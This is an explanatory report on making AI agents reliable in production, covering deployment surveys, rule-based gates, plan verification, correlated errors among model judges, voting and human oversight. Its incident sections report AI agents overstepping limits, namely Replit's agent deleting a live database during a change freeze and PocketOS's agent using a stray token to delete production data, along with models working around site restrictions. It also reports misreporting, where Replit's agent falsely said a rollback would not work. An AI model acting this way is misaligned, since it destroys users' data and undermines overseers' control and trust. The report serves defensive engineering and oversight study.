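In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied how companies build agents for real users. They received 306 survey responses between April and November 2025 and analysed the 86 that described systems in full or pilot use. They also interviewed 20 teams.

Most of these agents work within tight limits. In the survey, 68% run for at most about ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams use fixed workflows. For example, an agent that helps obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need and then identifies risks. The model completes each part. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment where its work must pass automatic checks.

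The teams also restrict access. One agent investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers but cannot change the live system. Another has the same permissions as the person using it. Companies often release agents to their own staff first, since errors do less harm there and experts are nearby.

Fourteen of the 20 teams use existing models without further training, partly because they would have to repeat the training whenever the model changed.

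Evaluation is less developed. Fifteen of the 20 teams have no set of test tasks with known answers, and rely on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their methods, 74% have people check outputs, 52% use a language model as a judge and 42% use fixed rules. Teams without test sets can keep an agent well within the range of tasks it handles reliably, but can't easily tell whether their limits are tighter than necessary.

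The percentages are rough because participants came largely from the researchers' professional networks and could skip questions. Sixty people answered the question about steps, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 12 points, even before accounting for any bias in who took part. The study shows that restrictions are common in working systems, but it can't show that they made those systems succeed because it has no comparison group of failed projects.

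### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The agent was working on software in development but could also reach the live data. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent was also told to show every proposed change before making it. Neither instruction stopped the deletion, so the freeze evidently did not block the agent's access.

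The agent then wrote that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already said that rollbacks covered database changes. A recovery feature is much less useful if people depend on the agent to tell them about it.

Afterwards, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases addresses the cause most directly, because it works even when the agent ignores an instruction.

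### The PocketOS deletion

A similar deletion happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*. The hosting company, Railway, has confirmed what happened in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to an account by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent ran into a problem with login details during a routine task in a test environment. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database. Crane said this took nine seconds. ICAEW, an accountancy body, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent but could do nothing.

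PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offers tokens limited to one project. Crane said there had been no warning that the token had such broad access, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious.

The agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands in git, a tool that records versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The agent instead deleted the volume through Railway's programming interface, which violated the purpose of the rule but arguably not its wording. Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had broken the rule and had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Such explanations are generated text and may not describe what caused the action.

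Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume's deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. The backups also disappeared from view. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour period to the API (Railway, *Changelog #0288*, 2026). It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make it clearer what each token can access.

Predefined tools limit an agent only if it has no other way to get access. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through a server with predefined tools and short-lived tokens, and writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's safer routes by using a token it found on the computer.

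In September 2026, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covered another reported loss, in which a coding agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

### Why limits belong outside the model

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during internal tests and everyday use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, most cases involved what the company calls persistence, in which a model that cannot finish a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

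Instructions failed in more than one way. In one test, they prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms, and the model submitted one. In another, the instructions were to stop before the final submission, but the model submitted the form several times because it expected a further confirmation page. Clearer wording might have prevented the first error but would not have prevented the second, because the model misunderstood the website rather than the rule. Software that blocked all submissions would have prevented both.

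Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a limit that does not depend on the model following instructions. Such limits can still have gaps. Several models got around a restriction built into some of the company's web tools, so engineers have to test these limits like any other software.

Even an instruction that nearly always works can fail regularly at scale. Suppose the refund agent obeys the £200 limit in 99.9% of the cases where it would otherwise pay more. With ten such cases a day, it breaks the limit about once every hundred days. A refund tool that correctly rejects any amount over £200 would prevent these failures.

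### Whether fewer tools make agents more accurate

Removing a tool prevents the agent from misusing it, but it is harder to establish whether a shorter list also helps the agent use the remaining tools correctly. Roig gave three open-weight models the same 29 tools in every run, including ten for web searches and version control that no task required. Because the list never varied, the results cannot show whether a shorter one would have helped. The tool descriptions also took up little more than 2,000 tokens, while those in some real collections take up tens of thousands.

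A narrow tool may help with one task and get in the way of another, especially when runs are short. To retrieve particular lines from a long file, a model could use a file reader that accepts line numbers or write its own Python program, which Roig notes would take far more text and offer more chances for error. But when a task required many folders and files, the single-purpose tools risked using up the limit of 20 rounds, while one Python program could create everything at once.

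Better tool design could prevent some of the failures that Roig observed. Models guessed the structure of a database instead of inspecting it, and irrelevant data misled them. A tool that returns only the current customer's orders would avoid both problems. These models date from 2025 and ran without extended reasoning, so newer ones may make such errors less often.

The shop can measure the effect by running the same requests with the full set of tools and with a reduced set, and it can test rewritten tool descriptions separately.

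### The cost of tight limits

Restrictions also exclude work that an agent could do well. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues conclude that companies deliberately give up capability for control. The loss grows when models improve but the limits stay the same, and Reid and colleagues say that agents' abilities have risen rapidly since late 2024.

Suppose a new model raises the refund agent's success rate from 90% to 98% on the 80 less common requests the shop receives each day. Letting the agent handle them would then save the shop an average of £1.80 per request (£3 saved, less 2% of £60), or £144 a day. If retesting costs £2,000, it pays for itself in two weeks. Until the shop retests, it keeps paying clerks for work the agent could do.

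The objection is strongest against limits that reflect what a particular model could do, such as the list of permitted requests or the maximum number of steps. The shop should review these limits with every new model, and may need to tighten some as well as loosen others. One team in the interviews kept older models running because newer ones broke its workflows.

Limits on damage go out of date more slowly. Restricting a token to a single project or delaying deletion by 48 hours barely hinders a capable agent, and a rare mistake can do just as much damage with a better model. Many shops similarly cap the refunds experienced clerks can give without a manager, even if those clerks rarely make mistakes.

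## Checking an agent's output before it takes effect

An agent can stay within all its limits and still do the wrong thing. When the refund agent sends £40 to the wrong card, it uses a permitted tool, stays under the £200 limit and takes the usual six steps. To stop that refund, the shop has to check it before the money moves.

### Propose, check, act

Under this pattern, the agent proposes an action, such as refunding £40 for a specific order to a specific card. The scaffold holds the proposal while a separate check, or validation layer, examines it. If the proposal passes, the software carries it out exactly as written. If it fails, the refund isn't made, and the scaffold either returns a description of the problem to the agent or sends the case to a clerk.

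*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes software that intercepts only the calls that would change data. When it blocks a call, it deletes it from the conversation and sends the agent an error message with advice on fixing the problem.

A developer can't assume that the system behind a tool will reject a bad request. The airline part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, is a common test for agents. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the airline policy states twice that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules, so an agent can cancel a ticket even when the policy forbids it.

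The check should read the shop's records itself. If it relies on the agent's summary of the payment record, it will repeat the agent's misreading. The shop should also limit retries. Suppose a check misses 10% of wrong refunds, and the agent proposes a different wrong refund after each block. The chance that one gets through within three attempts is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%.

### What each kind of check can establish

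| Check | What a pass establishes | Refund error it catches | Refund error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The proposal is complete and well formed | An amount with no currency | £400 instead of £40 |
| Business rules and limits | The action is within the general rules | £400, which is over the £200 limit | £40 to the card when £15 came from a gift card |
| Comparison with source records | The details match the shop's data | The same £40 to the card | A refund for the wrong one of two £40 kettles |
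| Running tests | The action has the expected effect in a copy of the shop | A refund that leaves the order open to a second claim | A wrong three-for-two refund, if no test covers such offers |
| Formal proof | Every path through a plan obeys the written rules | A plan that could pay before the customer confirms | A wrong destination, if nobody wrote a rule about destinations |
| Second model | Another model found no problem | A refund to the card of the customer's sister, who bought the kettle as a present | A split payment that both models misread |

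Ordinary code can do the first three checks on every refund with almost no compute. Tests suit programming best, because a coding agent's change can run in isolation before anyone uses it. A formal proof covers every possible path, but only for rules that someone has written down. A second model can check anything in the conversation, but its approval doesn't guarantee that the output is correct.

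Code can check most rules in some fields. *PROBE* (2026) sets 20 policies for a simulated flight-booking agent, and fixed rules can check 16 of them. The other four need judgement, such as deciding whether the customer explicitly confirmed. The refund agent faces the same problem when a customer replies, "Fine, but what about my gift card?"

Comparison with records is especially promising because the necessary evidence is often already there. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failures of multi-agent systems. Most runs contained evidence that would have stopped the failure, but no agent used it. In a third of the runs, the error was detected, but the response never removed it. The study concludes that rereading ignored evidence and comparing the agent's beliefs with its environment would address these failures, while periodically saving the agent's progress would help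 with few of them. AI tools helped label the runs, so the exact shares are uncertain.

### A query that ran correctly and answered the wrong question

*An operating model for enterprise AI agent reliability*, published by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks in August 2026, describes an agent that let health-insurance analysts query data in plain language. A clinical reviewer asked it for hospital readmission rates since January 2024 among Medicare Advantage members with congestive heart failure. Medicare Advantage is the privately run alternative to the US government's Original Medicare.

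The agent wrote a valid database query and returned a reasonable-looking figure. The reviewer found three mistakes:

- The figure included members of Original Medicare.
- The agent used an outdated list of diagnosis codes that left out newer codes for heart failure.
- The period began a year too early.

The automatic evaluation missed all three because the query ran and the result looked plausible.

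A second account, Thoughtworks' *How data agents fail and why its a context problem*, traces the first mistake. Two databases described the insurance plans under different names and at different levels of detail. The agent merged them under the one label they shared, "Medicare", and then wrote a correct query for the wrong group of people. Five of the agent's six steps had established controls, such as checks on the query's syntax and the type of data it returned. The mistake happened in the remaining step, where the agent matched the user's words to the data. The user accepted the figure, and a clinical reviewer noticed the problem days later.

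The two accounts word the question differently, and neither gives the wrong figure or the right one, so the size of the error is unknown. A plausibility check failed because it tests whether an answer is within the normal range, and the readmission rate for the wrong group of patients usually is. A £40 refund to a card is even more ordinary, since most refunds look like that.

Thoughtworks recommends testing each stage against an explicit requirement. For example, the system blocks the result unless "Medicare Advantage" translates to the plan code "MA" and the diagnosis list matches the latest approved version. These checks compare the agent's interpretation with source records before the query runs. They would have caught all three mistakes, but they are easier to write once someone knows what went wrong.

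### A rule-based gate and its false alarms

Before software can enforce a written policy, someone has to turn it into precise rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model draft the rules and ordinary code check them. One draft rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action, so it blocked the two lookup tools that authenticate customers. The code repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. The finished gate approves or blocks each tool call in microseconds, without a language model.

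The team tested the gate on τ²-bench with a small open-weight model as the agent. They counted violations with a separate, handwritten set of rules, because measuring the gate against its own rules would have been circular.

| Setting | Changes to data that broke a rule | Tasks solved | Tasks solved without breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 66.3% | 39.2% | 32.4% |
| Airline, gate | 2.6% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
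| Shop, no gate | 30.8% | 52.4% | 41.0% |
| Shop, gate | 6.9% | 50.2% | 47.8% |

The differences in tasks solved could be due to chance, but the gains in the last column are statistically significant. However, the gain in the shop shrinks from 6.8 points to 0.7 if the rules let one "yes" from the customer cover several changes. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes with the gate, which refused 226 attempts.

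Yu and colleagues looked for false alarms by running the gate's rules over recordings of the agent working without the gate. The handwritten rules agreed with all 228 refusals for the airline and with 153 of 159 for the shop. By this measure, about 4% of the shop refusals were false alarms.

False alarms were far more common in another benchmark, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. The gate treated any payee the user had not named as suspicious, so it refused a legitimate bill payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. On banking tasks with no attack, the success rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with 16 tasks this could be chance. In the worst-affected area, the gate lowered success on legitimate tasks by up to 76 points, so a rule that works well in one setting can block most useful work in another.

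Testing rules on old cases reveals some of these problems before release. During development, one rule blocked 95.9% of the relevant calls in runs that had solved their task. The refund shop could run each new rule on last month's correct refunds and count how many it would have blocked.

The gate's misses are just as relevant to the refund agent. In the shop, the gate missed 40 violations, and 21 of them broke two clauses that its rules left out. One of those clauses governs where refunds may go.

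The handwritten rules had missed some of these cases too. The team found the gap when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 160 of the agent's actions, and it disagreed with the rules on 77. In 30 cases, the model got facts wrong that could be checked against the record, such as treating a booking made 23 hours earlier as outside a 24-hour cancellation window. Another 43 disagreements were about how to interpret the policy, and only three exposed real gaps in the rules. A reviewer this unreliable would make a poor final check, but it can help engineers find missing rules.

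### Proving a plan before it starts

A gate that checks one action at a time can block a premature refund, but it can't make sure that the agent later tells the customer. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent first writes a complete plan as a flowchart with a condition at each branch. A proof program then tries to show that every path obeys the policy. If it can't, the agent gets an explanation and revises the plan.

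One of their airline rules requires a refund amount to come from the booking. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

- for every refund c, there is a lookup c′ such that c′.result ⇝ c.amount and c′.booking = c.booking

The arrow means that the amount depends on data from the lookup. The rule prevents an agent from inventing an amount or using another customer's booking. On its own, it would not prevent the agent from miscalculating the amount from the right booking, and it does not limit where the money goes.

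The agent can still depart from a verified plan, so a monitor checks each call as it happens. With GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 20% of tasks included a violation when the system only verified plans, and none did when it also used the monitor.

The full system had no violations across 207 tasks and four models. The monitor blocks anything that breaks the rules used to count violations, which makes this result less surprising. The team also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

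An agent that follows the rules can still fail to finish the job. With this system, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.4% of the shop tasks, but GPT-5.4-mini solved 35.1%. On long tasks with files and documents, even Opus solved only 18.6%.

He and colleagues compared their system with simpler guards. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6 on the airline tasks:

| Guard | Tasks with no violation | Tasks solved with no violation | Cost per task |
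|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 52% | $0.32 |
| Second model judges each action | 82% | 54% | $0.33 |
| Rule-based monitor | 86% | 56% | $0.34 |
| Proven plan and monitor | 100% | 88% | $0.80 |

The second model did not reduce violations here, although it helped the weaker GPT-5.4-mini. The large gain in tasks solved probably comes from the plan, which shows the agent what else it can do after a block. Writing and checking the rules took a few hours for each set of tasks.

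### Why checks miss the errors at the edge

The refund agent makes 31 mistakes a day on 1,000 requests. A check that catches 90% of them would leave 3.1. But people write rules and tests for the cases they know, so a check is likely to be weakest on unusual requests, where the agent also fails most often. Suppose it catches 90% of failures on ordinary requests, 60% on less usual ones and 20% on rare ones:

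| Kind of request | Failures a day | Left if the check catches 90% of every kind | Left if it is weaker on unusual requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Less usual | 8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Rare | 14 | 1.4 | 11.2 |
| All | 31 | 3.1 | 15.3 |

The remaining mistakes cost the shop £918 a day instead of £186, and 73% of them are on rare requests. A manager who tested the check by planting errors only in ordinary refunds would measure a 90% catch rate and miss the difference. The shop should therefore plant errors in every kind of request and record a separate catch rate for each.

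Even this weaker check is well worth having. Each mistake it catches saves £57 (the £60 loss, less £3 for the clerk), and each false alarm costs £3, so the check pays for itself if at least one in 20 of the refunds it blocks is a mistake. If it also stopped 2% of correct refunds, the shop would pay about £58 a day for false alarms and save about £895 a day on mistakes.

A check can also move the edge. With the check in place, 72 correct refunds and 3.2 wrong ones would go through among less usual requests, a success rate of 95.7%, just above the required 95%. Among rare requests, six correct refunds and 11.2 wrong ones would go through, a success rate of only 35%, so the shop should still send those requests straight to clerks.

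### Whether a second model makes the same mistakes

Several studies have found that models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how well one model can check another's output. If their mistakes were unrelated, the second model would catch most of what the first got wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An organization that picks the two best models available may therefore find their errors less independent than it expects.

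Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors weaken a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The earlier formula for repeated runs, applied to judges, shows that the nine were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

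All nine model judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. The panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best member alone was 71.8% accurate. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the judges' errors are debatable.

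Later studies found similar dependence on other material. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that a GPT model and Claude models shared some of their confident errors on hard science questions, but its evidence is weak because it had only 46 questions.

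None of these studies tested refunds, and a reviewer with the payment record could do better than one answering from memory. But *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that models reviewing agents' work overlook small factual errors and policy violations in long logs. On longer runs, they were 11 to 22 points less accurate at finding the first error. The shop should probably show its reviewer the proposed refund, the relevant rule and the payment record, and leave out most of the log.

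*JuryProbe* (2026) suggests relying on a panel's agreement more selectively. It estimates when judges are likely to miss the same false claim, and checks those approvals against source documents. For a refund, checking the payment record is better than asking another model.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can work very well when errors are nearly independent. When models wrote out the Tower of Hanoi solution in one go, they did well with up to five or six disks, but their success rate quickly fell to zero as more were added. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, in a system called MAKER that combines three techniques.

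Each call to the model produces one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the previous move and the current position. The model returns its move and the new position, and the system passes both to the next call, so the model never has to process a long history of moves.

**Voting.** The system asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer leads every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to a single rival answer, then:

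- chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle. Take a model that gets 99.8% of single moves right:

| Lead required | Chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right |
|---|---|
| 1 (the first answer wins) | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 99.2% |

The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. For ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, a lead of two would give a 99.6% chance.

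The system throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and asks again. It also rejects a new position unless each of the 20 disks appears in it exactly once. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Because long answers were rare, discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The main benefit was fewer moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

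The expected cost is approximately:

- cost = c × s × k / (v × (2p − 1))

Here c is the price of one answer, s the number of moves and v the share of answers that the system keeps. With a required lead of three votes, 99.8% accuracy and almost no discarded answers, the system needs about three answers per move, or 3.2 million in total. Asking for more moves at a time quickly becomes unaffordable, because two answers count as the same vote only if every move in them matches. At 99% accuracy per move, asking for 1,000 moves at a time would cost more than 10,000 times as much as asking for one at a time.

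The system completed the puzzle without a mistake. One move, number 10,241, needed 18 votes, far more than any other. In the wrong answers the paper prints for this move, the model mistook the bottom disk of a pile for the top one. Meyerson and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model's errors are not fully independent, even when the same prompt works on nearly every other move.

Voting makes things worse if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Suppose the refund agent chooses the right destination for a split payment 40% of the time and wrongly chooses the card the other 60%. The right answer wins 23% of the time if the winner must lead by three votes, and less than 2% of the time if it must lead by ten, so more votes would make the shop more confident in the wrong refund.

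### What the puzzle supplied, and attempts to go further

The Tower of Hanoi has several features that most work lacks:

- The researchers knew a complete strategy and put it in every prompt.
- Each move has one right answer under that strategy, and software can tell whether two answers match.
- The previous move and the current position contain everything the model needs for the next move.
- The steps are about equally hard, and the team could measure the model's accuracy on a sample before starting.
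- Wrong votes do no harm, because the system makes a move only after the vote.

A short program can also solve the puzzle, but Meyerson and colleagues, like Shojaee and colleagues before them, wanted to test how well models carry out a long procedure themselves. They leave open whether important real problems can be split up the same way.

They removed one of these advantages in a small experiment on multiplying large numbers, where models also proposed how to split the problem and voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is modest evidence that a system can find the steps itself, though in a field where every answer is still exactly right or wrong.

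*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents the million-step result as one case of the general principle that many small checks stop errors from spreading. It adds that the result matches its theory only in structure, because the theory assumes local checks that never certify a wrong answer, and a vote can certify one. The theory also doesn't cover debates between models, whose arguments can be persuasive but wrong.

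In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) try to apply the method to business tasks such as processing financial documents and routing customer requests. Different models answer each small step, and software then groups the answers with similar meanings before counting votes. The team, from the company Lyzr, reports an error rate of 3.4 per million and a 14,700-fold improvement in reliability.

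These figures depend on strong assumptions. The main calculation treats errors as independent and assumes that each step has a single correct answer. If each model is wrong 5% of the time, a majority of five independent models is wrong about 0.1% of the time. At the correlation that Kohli measured, five models would count as about two independent votes. The 14,700-fold improvement is also the ratio of a 5% error rate to 3.4 errors per million. To confirm such a low rate by testing, the team would need about 880,000 independent results without an error.

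The refund shop could still use voting for small questions with short answers, such as whether a customer's reply confirms the refund. It would first have to test the model on replies that clerks have labelled, to check that it is usually right about the awkward replies too.

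## Handing decisions to people

Routers, confidence thresholds and output checks all pass doubtful cases to a clerk. Most of the calculations so far assume that a clerk is available and decides the case correctly. Either assumption can be wrong, especially when many unusual requests arrive at once.

### Four ways to involve a person

When an action requires approval first, the agent proposes a refund and a clerk must agree before any money moves. This can stop any mistake the clerk notices, but someone has to look at every case. At one minute each, approving all 1,000 of the shop's daily requests would take 16.7 hours.

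With review afterwards, a clerk checks some of the refunds the agent has already approved, usually a sample. Customers don't have to wait, and the shop learns which kinds of request the agent gets wrong. But unless the shop holds payments for a day, the money has gone by the time the clerk finds a mistake.

In a takeover, the clerk receives the whole case and decides it. The shop does this with its 100 less usual and rare requests a day. A takeover takes the clerk longer per case than an approval, but the clerk can work from the records instead of judging a finished answer.

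A standing power to stop lets a manager halt the agent at any time. This helps when a fault affects many cases, as a bad software update can, but it is little use against one fast action. For example, the founder of PocketOS was monitoring the agent that deleted the company's database in nine seconds.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards is harder if the method matters as well as the result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to stand in for the whole group, but its figures were close enough to pass the laboratory's test. The researchers discovered this only when they looked at how the agent had worked. Records of agents' work can also be long. In another case the paper cites, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a single question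 about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages total 7,230 words, which take about half an hour to read.

### What a reviewer needs

Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. In the systems they observed, developers focused on ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, because these are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

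The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), reviewers need the power to override a decision, the authority to do so without fear of repercussions, and all the information they need to evaluate it. A later EDPS checklist (2026) adds that oversight should be proportionate to the risk.

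For the refund agent, this comes down to four things:

- **Time:** the clerk has minutes for an unusual case, not seconds.
- **Information:** the screen shows the payment record itself, with £25 from a card and £15 from a gift card, next to the proposed refund.
- **Skill:** the clerk knows how the policy divides a split payment.
- **Authority:** the clerk can refuse a refund without missing a productivity target or annoying a manager.

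A prompt that asks only "Refund £40 to card?" fails on information, however careful the clerk is.

The information people need to make a decision can be brief. The laboratory's lead researcher checked another analysis with a simple plot of a fly's left and right leg positions, which should alternate as it walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong. But the plot would still look plausible if every label were off by one video frame, which can happen when an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one. A quick visual check should therefore be paired with an automatic one.

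### Whether professionals catch faulty advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The consultants who did worse with GPT-4 on a case beyond its abilities are a likely example. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested for this bias directly.

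Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

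Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over six cases, only three of which contained planted errors. If the errors affected only those three, the loss on them was about 28 points.

The course evidently did not make the physicians immune to faulty advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group, so it could not test this. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the result does not show whether physicians given faulty advice did worse than they would have without it.

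Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, separated useful trust from harmful trust. They had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

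In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (65%). They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign this support at random, so some of the gap may come from questions that were more confusing. Still, evidence that looks relevant can make a wrong answer more persuasive. A clerk might see that the agent correctly quoted the card number from the payment record and overlook the gift card on the next line.

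By the study's counts, the system was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the sources, about five percentage points better than the physicians' final accuracy on the full set. Letting a person overrule a system improves the results only if the person overrules it in the right cases.

### Approval by habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent before it stops or the user steps in), compared with 5% for new users.

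Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the data do not show whether the interruptions came in time or prevented any harm. Users most often interrupted to give missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Software is easier to test than most work, so the pattern may not hold in other fields.

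*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to act. Most of these actions are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from a controlled test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

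Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most approvals with an automatic check. The testers were not risking their own projects, so real developers may be more careful. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve 59% of them.

The shop could easily create the same conditions. The agent gets 99% of ordinary refunds right, so a clerk who approves every one without reading it is also right 99% of the time. At one refund a minute, the clerk passes the 50th request within the first hour. Passi and Singh note that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent.

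### Remedies for automation bias

One remedy is to tell reviewers which cases need attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, who received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, and a rating and traffic light for each case. The rating and traffic light were based on the average of three estimates by models from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

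The trial tested the two cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light also depends on models that tend to make the same mistakes, and a green light on a wrong answer could make a reviewer less careful. Ordinary code is more dependable for some of the shop's cases, because it can highlight every order with two payment methods regardless of what the models output.

Another approach is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's advice. Chanda and colleagues had every physician do this, and the physicians still changed a third of their right answers to follow wrong advice. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show how much the procedure helped.

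Asking people for fewer, larger decisions may also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have found a mistake, so this is only weak evidence that they review plans more carefully.

The shop can test its reviewers by planting wrong refunds among the real proposals and using software to block payment of the planted ones. If the reviewers approve most of them, the shop learns that its checkpoint isn't working before a customer finds out.

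### How many cases people can handle

At five minutes each, the shop's 100 daily handovers take 8.3 hours. In January, gift cards might raise the number of rare requests from 20 to 200 a day. Adding the 80 less usual requests, the clerks would then handle 280 cases, which would take 23.3 hours. The shop's total requests would rise by 18%, but the clerks' workload would nearly triple.

Suppose two clerks each have seven hours a day for this work. They can decide 168 cases a day, so 112 are left over each day and 560 after five days. Once the number of rare requests returns to normal, the clerks can decide 68 extra cases a day and need more than eight working days to clear the backlog. If they instead try to decide all 280 cases each day, they have three minutes per case when the mix of cases is hardest.

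Delays begin before the clerks run out of time, because cases arrive unevenly. For a single clerk, with random arrivals and widely varying handling times, a standard result from queueing theory is:

- average wait = average handling time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the clerk's time spent on cases. With five-minute cases, the average wait is 20 minutes when the clerk is busy 80% of the time and 95 minutes at 95%. A shop that plans for its clerks to be busy all day has no spare capacity for a surge in cases.

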